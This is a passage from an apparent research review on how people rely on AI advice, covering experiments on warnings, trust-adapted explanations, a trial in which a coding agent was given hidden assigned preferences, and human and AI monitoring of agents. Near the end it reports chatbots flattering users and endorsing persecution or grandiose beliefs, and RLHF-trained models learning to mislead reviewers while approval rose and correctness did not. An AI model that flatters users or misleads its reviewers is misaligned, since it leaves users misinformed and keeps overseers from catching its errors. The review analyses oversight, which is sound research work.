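The stated accuracy clearly affected people who felt confident, but the five-point difference among unsure people could be due to chance. Following an AI that is barely better than a coin toss does little harm when a person's own prediction is also a guess, but it is more harmful when they feel unsure despite having good reasons for their answer.

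### Warnings about errors

A developer can also stress that an AI makes mistakes. Vicente and Matute tested this in three experiments on an imaginary medical task. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI's recommendation appeared above each picture. It was wrong in 10 of 60 cases, always on samples in which one particular colour had a narrow majority of 60 to 40.

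In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or neither statement. In the other two, with 198 and 243 adults, some participants read a general warning that AI systems are "not infallible" and can be biased. The table compares participants' errors on the samples where the AI was wrong with their errors on equally close samples where it was right.

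| Experiment | Message | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 5% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 6% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 6% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 3% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 5% |

In the first two experiments, the warnings reduced over-reliance with almost no increase in under-reliance. They did better than most corrections, probably because anyone who looked carefully at a sample could usually see the answer. In the third experiment, people without any AI misclassified only 4% of the samples on which the AI was wrong. A warning only had to make people look at the picture instead of accepting the AI's label, which fits the idea that people follow an AI partly to save effort. The same warning may help much less with questions that people can't check for themselves.

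The evidence is also weaker than it appears in the table. Vicente and Matute found no significant difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups, yet they conclude that stressing the error rate works better than stressing the equivalent accuracy. Only the "20% wrong" group reliably outperformed the group with no message, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted cases. In the third experiment, the general warning had no reliable effect while people were using the AI.

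People seemed to accept wrong advice more from lack of attention than from lack of information. In the first experiment, students who read nothing about accuracy estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. Those who had read "20% wrong" guessed 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" guessed 35%. The students who read nothing estimated the error rate most accurately but still accepted the most wrong advice.

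Participants also kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, those who had used the AI without a warning went on to misclassify 24% of the samples it had got wrong, compared with 15% for those who had read the warning and 6% for those who had never had the AI's help. Vicente and Matute argue that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's bias, because only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so this experiment alone does not establish that the warning helped. The second experiment supports the claim better, with error rates after the AI was switched off of about 14% for the warned group and 28% for the unwarned group.

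### Disclaimers, highlighting and missing conclusions

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of presenting a language model's advice to make people consider it more carefully. They recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from an American law school admission test and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy at both stages. On the logic questions, right and wrong advice were equally common. One group saw the plain advice, and the others saw one of these versions:

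- a *disclaimer*, which added a sentence telling people to verify the information;
- *highlighting*, which coloured the words that the model had been less certain to produce;
- a *missing conclusion*, which gave the argument or the steps of the calculation but left people to work out the answer.

The table gives both error rates among people whose first answer differed from the advice. For the jars, advice counts as right if moving toward it would have improved the person's estimate, and any move toward the advice counts as accepting it.

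| Version of the advice | Logic: right advice rejected | Logic: wrong advice accepted | Jars: right advice rejected | Jars: wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 56% | 9% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 29% | 44% | 9% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 48% | 38% | 7% | 77% |
| Missing conclusion | 42% | 37% | 33% | 57% |

On the logic questions, highlighting cut over-reliance by 18 points and raised under-reliance by 14, though the rise could be due to chance. For the jars, leaving out the conclusion cut over-reliance by 28 points and raised under-reliance by 24. Without the conclusion, people had to finish a calculation to learn what the model recommended, and many apparently decided it wasn't worth the trouble. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own first answer.

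The disclaimer was the only version that lowered both errors on the logic questions. This is surprising because the same sentence appeared under every answer, right or wrong. It may have led people to read the arguments more critically, much as the video that explained language models as machines made viewers more sensitive to contradictions. But the statistical support is weak. Neither drop was clearly significant, and the result depends on the ratio between the rates at which people accepted right and wrong advice (p = 0.04, one of several such comparisons). The improvement did not recur with the jars, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

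None of the versions significantly changed people's final accuracy. Across all four groups, correct answers to the logic questions rose from 36% before the advice to 46% after it. Always accepting the advice would have given 50%, and choosing the correct answer whenever either the person or the AI had it would have given 62%. On these questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they rightly did so.

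### Answering before seeing the advice

Bo and colleagues had everyone answer before seeing the advice because they expected people who saw it immediately to think less and rely on it too much. Their experiment can't test this because every group answered first. It does show that answering first doesn't always prevent over-reliance, since people given the plain advice still accepted 56% of wrong answers to the logic questions. Jones and colleagues' participants also committed to an answer and rated their confidence in it first, and many still gave in to the advice.

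The payment rules may have inflated switching in Bo and colleagues' experiment. Participants could earn a bonus for either answer, so someone torn between two options could choose one at each stage and be fairly sure of winning something. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged people to hedge, in which case some apparent over-reliance was a sensible way to earn money.

Spillner and colleagues compared the two procedures in an experiment on student dropouts and found that answering before seeing the advice increased over-reliance, contrary to earlier work. Committing to an answer gives people something to compare with the advice, but they can benefit only if they then examine why the two differ. On present evidence, an organisation can't assume that requiring a first answer will improve reliance.

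### Adjusting support to the person's current trust

Most of these corrections treat everyone alike, although some people rely on an AI too much and others too little. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried to reduce reliance in the first group and increase it in the second. Laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, in sequences of 30 problems. For each problem, participants gave an answer, saw an AI's prediction and stated confidence, answered again and learned the correct answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

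These trust ratings predicted what doctors did next. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Regular outcome feedback had therefore not brought their reliance on the AI to a stable, sensible level, since it still rose and fell with their trust.

Srinivasan and Thomason then had the AI add an explanation supporting its answer when trust fell below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust rose above 8. In one test, a real language model, LLaMA-3.1, gave 30 people this adaptive advice on the science questions, while another 30 received its predictions without explanations.

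| Measure | No adjustment | Adjusted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Correct final answers when trust was low or high | 58% | 68% |

Each explanation reduced the error it targeted. Across the low-trust and high-trust problems together, the two error rates totaled 84 percentage points without the adjustment and 68 with it, so the reduction in one error was not fully offset by an increase in the other. Showing explanations on every problem was generally less useful and sometimes made decisions worse.

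Part of this success may come from how the model produced its counterarguments. The researchers ran the model ten times on each question and used the majority answer as its prediction. It could offer a counterargument only if at least one run had reached the other answer. A counterargument therefore also showed that the runs had given different answers, which meant the prediction was more likely to be wrong. People may have benefited from this signal as well as from the adjustment to their trust.

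The comparison is also only partly random. The experimenters assigned people to groups at random, but each person's trust depended on what happened during the session, including the explanations. People who still had low trust late in the adjusted session may have differed from people with low trust at the same point in the other group.

Slowing people down had mixed results. A ten-second pause before the final answer, used only when trust was high, reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, users instead saw a message that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra work. This did little to make sceptical users take its advice.

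The method requires a measure of how much a person trusts the AI at each moment, and people at work are unlikely to report this after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar records. Their best estimate had a correlation of only 0.51 with the reported ratings, and none of their methods reliably identified the moments of very high or low trust. The participants who gave these ratings also got immediate feedback on every answer, which many workplaces can't provide.

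Takayanagi and colleagues propose adjusting people's confidence in themselves instead. They calculate that this could improve joint performance by nearly 50%, but they did not test it by changing anyone's confidence. The figure comes from comparing decisions people happened to feel confident about with decisions they felt unsure about. It also assumes that someone could lower a person's confidence when the AI is right and raise it when the AI is wrong, but anyone who could tell which predictions were wrong could simply withhold them.

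## Evidence from professionals and from records of everyday use

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or online workers who spent a few minutes on each question and had little to lose by getting it wrong. Studies of professionals observe experts on tasks that can last an hour or more, and records of everyday use cover decisions that matter to the people making them. However, researchers have seldom varied the AI's status in these settings, so they can measure how far people follow an AI but rarely whether the AI's presentation is the reason. It is also hard to tell good reliance from bad, because often nobody knows the right answer, and some questions have no single right answer.

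### A coding agent with randomly assigned preferences

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of policies and treatments. Each participant spent about an hour analyzing data with Claude Code, a coding agent, which is a language model that can run programs and edit files as well as give advice. The AI company Anthropic makes Claude Code and also published the trial.

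The data came from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidized an advisory service for its members. Participants estimated how much the service raised productivity and recommended whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家).

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four judgment calls, each with two defensible options, that the analysis involved before the recommendation.

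| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels of productivity, with statistical adjustment | Compare changes in productivity over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
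| Recommendation | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

For each decision a participant made, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour, and participants did not know this. According to the German news site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions required the agent to argue honestly for that option, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly favoured the other one.

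The coin flips avoid the problem of coincidental agreement. A participant's own views can't have affected a coin, so if participants chose the agent's side more than half the time, the agent must have influenced them.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. This means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (p < 0.001).

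Many participants may have had no opinion to give up. According to KIberblick, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a side on 77% of decisions, and on 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent contradicted them, 53 points more than when it agreed with them. The 60% rate is well above the 35% in Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropouts, though an analyst loses less by switching between two defensible methods than by abandoning a prediction that may be right.

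KIberblick likens the result to anchoring, the tendency of the first number or proposal in a discussion to pull later judgments toward it. The agent usually spoke first, but it also supplied arguments and did much of the work, and the trial can't separate these influences. Another trial could do so by having the agent name an option without arguing for it, and by varying whether it spoke before or after the analyst.

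The agent's instructions probably made it more one-sided than usual. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. But an ordinary agent is not neutral either. Without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

### A weaker effect on the final recommendation

The agent's preference had less influence on the recommendation itself. Participants were 17 points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.069). Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could lead people to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. The estimated effect was 23 points, but it was also uncertain (p = 0.110). Each participant made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial measured these two effects much less precisely.

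The agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. For example, an analyst who measures yield per hectare may find a gain above the board's threshold, while one who measures yield per unit of cost finds a gain below it. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations just from which options the agent had favored in the four analytical decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. With 50 participants, that is about ten more correct predictions. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. The mechanism is still plausible, since a participant could resist the agent's opinion about the policy and yet reach the conclusion that the agent's methods led to.

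The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters little for an effect as large as 72 points, but more for results close to the threshold for statistical significance, such as the one for the recommendation.

### What participants said about their choices

Afterwards, participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick also reports that nobody suspected the agent's positions had been assigned, and that people who had followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

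The results don't quite establish that participants failed to notice the agent's influence. Someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason for using that measure, and may see no need to add where they first heard it. An analyst who agrees with a colleague's good argument and repeats it later has not been fooled. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along with the agent.

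The omission still matters because a reader who sees a specialist's reasoned defence of each choice cannot know that a different coin flip would probably have produced an equally reasoned defence of the opposite choice. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness.

### Why following the agent was not over-reliance

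Neither option in this trial was wrong, so an analyst who followed the agent on all four decisions did not over-rely on it in the usual sense, and one who rejected it every time did not under-rely on it. For the same reason, researchers can't calculate how often people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, or measure discrimination, which is how well people tell the two apart.

Following the agent could even have been sensible. If two methods are equally good, an analyst has little reason to spend much time choosing between them, and taking a competent assistant's suggestion saves effort without reducing accuracy.

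One possible harm is that the choice no longer reflects the judgment of the person responsible for it. Whether to count every farm equally or give large farms more weight depends partly on whose interests the cooperative should serve. An analyst might have formed a view on this after hearing the case for each option, but the agent argued for only one. To find out how often this happened, researchers could give some participants the best argument for each option and compare their choices with those of people who heard only one side. The researchers suggest that agents should present both arguments or ask for the user's view first.

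Another possible harm arises only when many analysts use the same agent. Suppose two analysts study the same data and each makes four choices between two options. If, without an agent, each is equally likely to choose either option, they will make the same four choices about 6% of the time (1 in 16). If both use an agent that always favours the same options, and each follows it 86% of the time, they will make the same four choices about 33% of the time. A reader who took their agreement as independent confirmation would be misled. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of false consensus for this reason.

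### Whether experience or trust made a difference

IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. With fifty participants, the trial was too small to rule out a modest difference. Just under a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis, and all fifty were new to the subject of farming, so the trial doesn't show how a veteran agricultural economist would have responded.

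Of the analyses done with the agent, 6% had a serious flaw in their method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. This comparison was not randomized. All 50 participants in the trial had the agent, and random assignment determined only what it favoured, so the people who worked without it may have differed in skill or motivation. The 49-point gap is large enough that the agent probably accounts for some of it, but the true benefit could be much smaller.

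The two results may be connected. People have good reason to think an agent is competent when it writes sound code quickly. They may then also trust its judgment on questions where coding skill gives it no special authority, such as how a cooperative should weigh large farms against small ones. The trial can't confirm this, because every participant used the same capable agent under the same name, but it does show that an AI can have great influence without an impressive title.

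Expertise mattered more in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science used the same AI agent on a hiring test from a large American company, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinized the agent's work, even though this meant completing less of the test.

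Expertise may mainly help people find errors, which would explain the different results. The hiring test included invalid solutions that an expert could catch, while both options in the coin-flip trial were valid. This explanation is tentative because the study was small and people may be more careful than usual when they have to explain their thinking aloud.

### Clinicians who reject good advice

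Medical cases more often have a known diagnosis, so researchers can measure both kinds of error. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) brings together four studies in which 330 clinicians made more than 15,000 decisions with an AI's help. The cases included MRI scans, electrocardiograms and X-rays, and the clinicians ranged from trainees to sub-specialists.

Clinicians and AI agreed up to 81% of the time, but some of that agreement may be coincidental. Campagner and colleagues therefore also consider the clinician's first answer, as Schemmer and colleagues did, and calculate two odds ratios. The first compares over-reliance with correct rejection of wrong advice, and a high value is a sign of *automation bias*, or accepting a machine's recommendations too readily. The second compares under-reliance with correct acceptance of right advice, and a high value is a sign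 of *self-anchoring*, or sticking to one's own first answer.

For the MRI scans, the self-anchoring ratio was 6.94. For example, if clinicians had wrongly kept a mistaken answer in 10% of all decisions, the AI would have corrected them in only about 1.6% of decisions. They would have used roughly one in seven of the chances the AI gave them to fix a mistake. The AI influenced decisions about X-rays most, although Campagner and colleagues also identify automation bias as a problem with AI's influence on clinicians.

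*A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2025) describes another case of under-reliance. In an experiment, an AI tool for reading X-rays outperformed two thirds of the radiologists, yet giving them its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They frequently overrode the AI's confident predictions with their own. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' research behaved similarly.

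Physicians in the X-ray experiment with AI and human labels made the opposite mistake of following wrong advice. But someone who can't tell good advice from bad will make both mistakes, and a grander description of the AI would at best stop them from rejecting good advice.

Campagner and colleagues list a system's "reputational prestige" among the things that shape a user's initial confidence in it, along with the user's previous experience of the system. They propose matching the AI to the user's role, skill and tendency to rely on advice. This makes sense because a novice who disagrees with an AI may be right to defer to it even if a specialist would not be.

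### Quiz players choosing when to consult an AI

In most experiments, participants see the AI's answer before deciding whether to rely on it. At work, people often have to decide whether to let an AI handle a task before they know what it will produce. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied both decisions in two quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players, some of whom had appeared on national game shows.

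The players formed nine teams, and before each round every team picked two of 16 AI agents as teammates. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Their nicknames, such as "RodeRunner" and "Magicarp", hid who had built the agents and with which models, so players had to judge them by how they performed.

On one type of question, any player or agent could interrupt to answer. A right answer earned ten points, while a wrong interruption lost five and barred the whole team from answering that question. A team that distrusted an agent could mute it for the rest of the game. In one match, an agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after the words "a large-headed man with a multi-colored top hat". The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

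Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. Together, those eight teams gained 79% of what they could have gained with perfect foresight. An agent's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team muted it. But 73% of muting decisions came later than the ideal moment, by which time the agent may already have lost the team points. The ninth team, a strong one, muted too aggressively and missed chances to benefit.

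On the other type of question, the team first agreed on an answer, then saw its two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Teams failed to use correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and gave up a correct answer for wrong advice in 1.7%. Both rates are far lower than in most laboratory experiments. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues combined, people rejected about two thirds of the correct advice that contradicted them.

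Several things could explain this. The players knew the subject, discussed each answer with teammates and learned the correct answer soon afterwards. They also improved with practice, and their share of wrong answers on these questions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people needed outcome feedback to tell a good advisor from a bad one, and a quiz provides much more of that feedback than many jobs do.

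When a team of players had a wrong first answer and one of its two agents agreed with it, the team rejected the right answer 64.5% of the time. Highly skilled teams were especially prone to this.

Confidence scores were little help when players and agents disagreed, because choosing the more confident answer was barely better than chance. On a question about the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one agent wrongly answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped more, making players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players trusted explanations for features such as quotations, whereas correct answers were associated with other features, such as coherent reasoning.

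### How supervision of coding agents changes with experience

Experiments last hours at most. Companies that run AI systems can see how people use them over months, though they usually can't see whether a given decision was right. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise Claude Code. By default, the agent asks permission before each action, but users can let it act without asking and can interrupt it at any time.

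| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent approves all its own actions | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

(A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, from when it starts until it stops.)

Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they supervise the agent, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The first row alone would suggest that people become complacent as they get used to the agent, but the second row complicates that interpretation.

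That may be true, but a higher rate of interruptions doesn't prove closer attention. Users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while users who have switched off the requests can only interrupt the agent. Switching off the requests would therefore lead to some increase in interruptions even if people were watching less closely than before.

In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Nobody recorded how often the agent made an error and the user did not interrupt, so these figures can't show whether users relied on the agent appropriately.

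The difference between newer and experienced users may also partly reflect who kept using the agent. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February 2026 had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are probably more skilled, and keener on the agent, than most people who try it. The employee survey on AI roles had a similar problem.

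Supervising less can also be the right response to a better agent. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Similarly, a high approval rate on its own is weak evidence of careless review. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, a security newsletter, reports that people approve 93% of agents' requests. A careful reviewer would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless.

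People also check less when checking takes more work. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the actions that agents took on the simplest tasks through Anthropic's service for developers, and in 67% of those on highly complex tasks. One explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps. Claude Code partly compensates by stopping to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

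Records like these can easily mislead, as *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) shows. The study followed 669 software developers in 103 projects before and after AI agents began contributing code. Their reviews of other people's code became faster, less detailed and more permissive, which could be mistaken for complacency caused by the agents. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers in projects without any agent activity, so the agents were probably not the cause. The arrival of agents was associated with 76.8% longer descriptions of code changes and somewhat more testing. Anthropic's data on approvals and interruptions have no comparison group of this kind.

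### Personal conversations with a chatbot

People also ask chatbots about their relationships, their beliefs and what they should do with their lives. Few of these questions have an answer that a researcher could mark as right, and the person asking may have no colleague to check the reply. In Sharma and colleagues' *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the researchers analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, using a method designed to protect users' privacy. They looked for what they call *disempowerment potential*, meaning a risk that the conversation would lead the user to do one of the following:

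- form a distorted picture of reality;
- make value judgments that are not authentically their own;
- act against their own values.

This definition fills part of the gap that the coin-flip trial exposed. Its criteria for influence are whether a person's beliefs are accurate and whether their judgments and actions are their own, so it can apply where no option is objectively right. However, someone has to decide which values are authentically a person's own, and a transcript provides limited evidence of that. The definition also measures risk, so a conversation can count as severe even if the user ignored everything the chatbot said.

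Severe cases were rare, occurring in fewer than one in a thousand conversations (fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample). They were substantially more common in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships and lifestyle. A low rate can still affect many people when a service has many users. The prevalence of disempowerment potential also rose over the period studied.

In some of the patterns the researchers describe, people treated the chatbot much as they might treat an authority. Claude sometimes gave definitive moral verdicts on people described only by the user. It also wrote complete personal messages on matters that depended on the user's values, and users appeared to send them word for word. In other conversations, it used emphatic, flattering language to confirm users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a grand destiny. This last pattern looks less like deference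 to a superior, because the user supplied the belief and the chatbot agreed with it. An AI can also gain influence by endorsing what people already think.

Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more disempowerment potential. They may have valued a clear verdict or a ready-made message at the time, whatever its later effect on them. A developer who used such ratings to decide which answers were best would therefore risk making the chatbot more authoritative and flattering in the conversations where users are least able to check it.

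## What status effects mean for human oversight of AI

Human oversight works only if reviewers catch enough of an AI's errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Poor interfaces, too little time and lapses of attention can all cause reviewers to miss those cues. When reviewers do notice them, the AI's perceived status can also affect how readily they reject the output.

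### The reviewer as a detector

The number of errors that get past a reviewer follows from a simple formula:

flawed outputs passed = flawed outputs × chance that the reviewer accepts a flawed one

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them flawed, and a reviewer accepts 30% of the flawed ones, so 15 get through. If a grander title for the same AI raises that rate to 50%, 25 flawed outputs get through, which is two thirds more.

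A lowly AI has a cost too, because reviewers reject more of its sound outputs. Suppose they reject 10% of the 950 sound outputs when the AI seems lowly. If the grander title lowers their threshold for accepting outputs and leaves their discrimination unchanged, signal detection theory predicts that this rate will fall to about 3.5%. (The calculation assumes that impressions of sound and flawed outputs follow bell curves of equal width.)

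| | AI seems lowly | AI seems authoritative |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs passed | 15 | 25 |
| Sound outputs rejected | 95 | 34 |

The title may also lead reviewers to check outputs less carefully. They might then accept 50% of flawed outputs and still reject 10% of sound ones, in which case the higher status would bring no benefit.

Real reviewers can do worse than the ones in this example. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system that evaluates teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct outputs. At those rates, the reviewers in this example would miss 28 of the 50 flawed outputs, and fewer than one in five of their rejections would be justified, because sound outputs far outnumber flawed ones.

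### Why a second reviewer may add little

If two reviewers each miss 30% of flawed outputs and their misses are independent, they will both miss the same 9% on average, or 4.5 of the 50 flawed outputs. But reviewers who see the same title and the same confident wording may defer to the AI on the same cases.

Suppose two reviewers check the same 50 flawed outputs. Both defer to the AI on the same 10 and independently miss 12.5% of the other 40, so each still misses 30% overall. About 10.6 flawed outputs get past both of them (10 + 40 × 0.125²). The second reviewer catches only about 4 of the 15 flaws that the first one missed, instead of the 10 or 11 expected if all their misses were independent. Adding more reviewers who defer on the same 10 outputs could not bring the number missed below 10. An organisation that scored its reviewers individually would not notice the problem, because each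 would still have a 30% miss rate.

A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval has another reason to defer. An organisation could hide that approval, along with the AI's name and stated confidence. This would remove some shared causes of deference, though the same plausible argument could still mislead both reviewers.

Reviewers are more useful together when they have different weaknesses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate when reviewers pool their findings. The experiment doesn't show how much human reviewers overlap in the errors they catch,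 but the same method could measure it.

### Approving an agent's actions

When an AI agent asks permission to act, wrongly refusing often causes only a delay, while wrongly approving can lead to deleted data or an exposed password. This is a reason for the reviewer to be cautious and for the agent to be presented modestly. The reviewer's approval rate alone can't show how cautious they are.

People never see most of what agents do at the leading AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI monitors do most of the review of AI research and development at these companies, and that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The monitor's perceived status therefore matters for human oversight, as well as the agent's.

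Suppose a monitor flags 80% of the 50 flawed actions in the example, and a person reviews only the flagged ones. The other ten go through unreviewed. If the reviewer accepts 30% of the 40 flagged actions, 12 more go through, for a total of 22. If the agent's higher status raises the acceptance rate to 50%, the total rises to 30. A more careful reviewer can catch more of the 40 flagged actions, but catching any of the other ten requires someone to check a sample of unflagged actions. People who think highly of the monitor may take its flags more seriously but see less need for that check.

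Delay matters too, because an agent may already have acted by the time a person reads the flag. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes measuring the time from action to flag, from flag to review, and from review to repair. A surge of flags could lengthen the wait even if reviewers judge every case correctly.

### Reviewing AI-assisted analysis

Reviewers often can't draw a clear line between a flawed data analysis and a sound one. In the coin-flip trial, for instance, a reviewer checking for errors could have correctly approved either option at every step. To catch influence through such choices, a reviewer needs to see the options the analyst didn't choose.

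Fluent writing can also hide flaws. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators gave mostly positive scores to a language model's answers even when the content was biased, contradictory or outdated. Well-structured answers encouraged them to fill gaps and reconcile contradictions themselves. A reviewer who does this may not notice that the answer was flawed.

Hiding where an analysis came from removes one source of status. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) had three experts score 280 runs of AI-assisted social science without knowing which set-up produced each one. In one set-up, a lead researcher could refuse to approve a study, and refusing a flawed study counted as a success. This measure suits oversight's purpose of stopping bad work, but a researcher who approved nothing would never fail on it, so an evaluation of reviewers also has to count the sound studies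 they reject.

### Rating answers used to train models

People also review AI outputs during training. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they compare a language model's answers. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. A rater who approves a flawed answer therefore influences the answers later users receive. With thousands of raters, individual errors tend to cancel out, but a shared preference does not, for the same reason that a second deferential reviewer adds little.

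Confident wording seems to affect ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that raters were less likely to see errors in more assertive answers. It also suggests that better answers may simply sound more assertive, although the pattern for errors held whether or not the researchers had told the model to change its tone.

Raters may dislike hedging more than they like certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* examined four collections of preference data and found hedges in 4.47% of preferred texts and 5.02% of rejected ones. Emphatic expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The practical result could be much the same, though, because a model that learns not to hedge will sound confident even if it never says it is certain. In the paper's trivia experiment, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about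 as often as on emphatic ones.

Reward models can show a much stronger bias. The one tested in *Relying on the Unreliable* gave plain answers an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. All the reward models tested in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) favoured answers that stated high confidence, to varying degrees.

More recent reward models have the same problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the leader on a standard benchmark. A good reward model should rank an unhedged right answer first, then a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. All five preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking the right answer fell by an average of 22.6% when that answer was hedged.

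Fein and colleagues then identified the pattern of activity inside the reward models that distinguished hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it. After that, each reward model scored plain answers higher when it could identify the right answer, and hedged answers higher when it could not. This is better than rewarding hedges everywhere, which would only teach a language model to sound unsure.

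Other corrections may make overconfidence worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's length bias can lead training to favor other features instead, most likely expressed confidence and sycophancy.

The bias against hedging is not universal. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset in which an AI (GPT-4V) had rated answers to questions about images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. Developers who replace human raters with an AI may therefore get different preferences about hedging, though not necessarily better ones.

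In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how people reviewed language models' outputs before and after the models were trained for human approval. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. Training raised reviewers' approval of the outputs by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved correctness.

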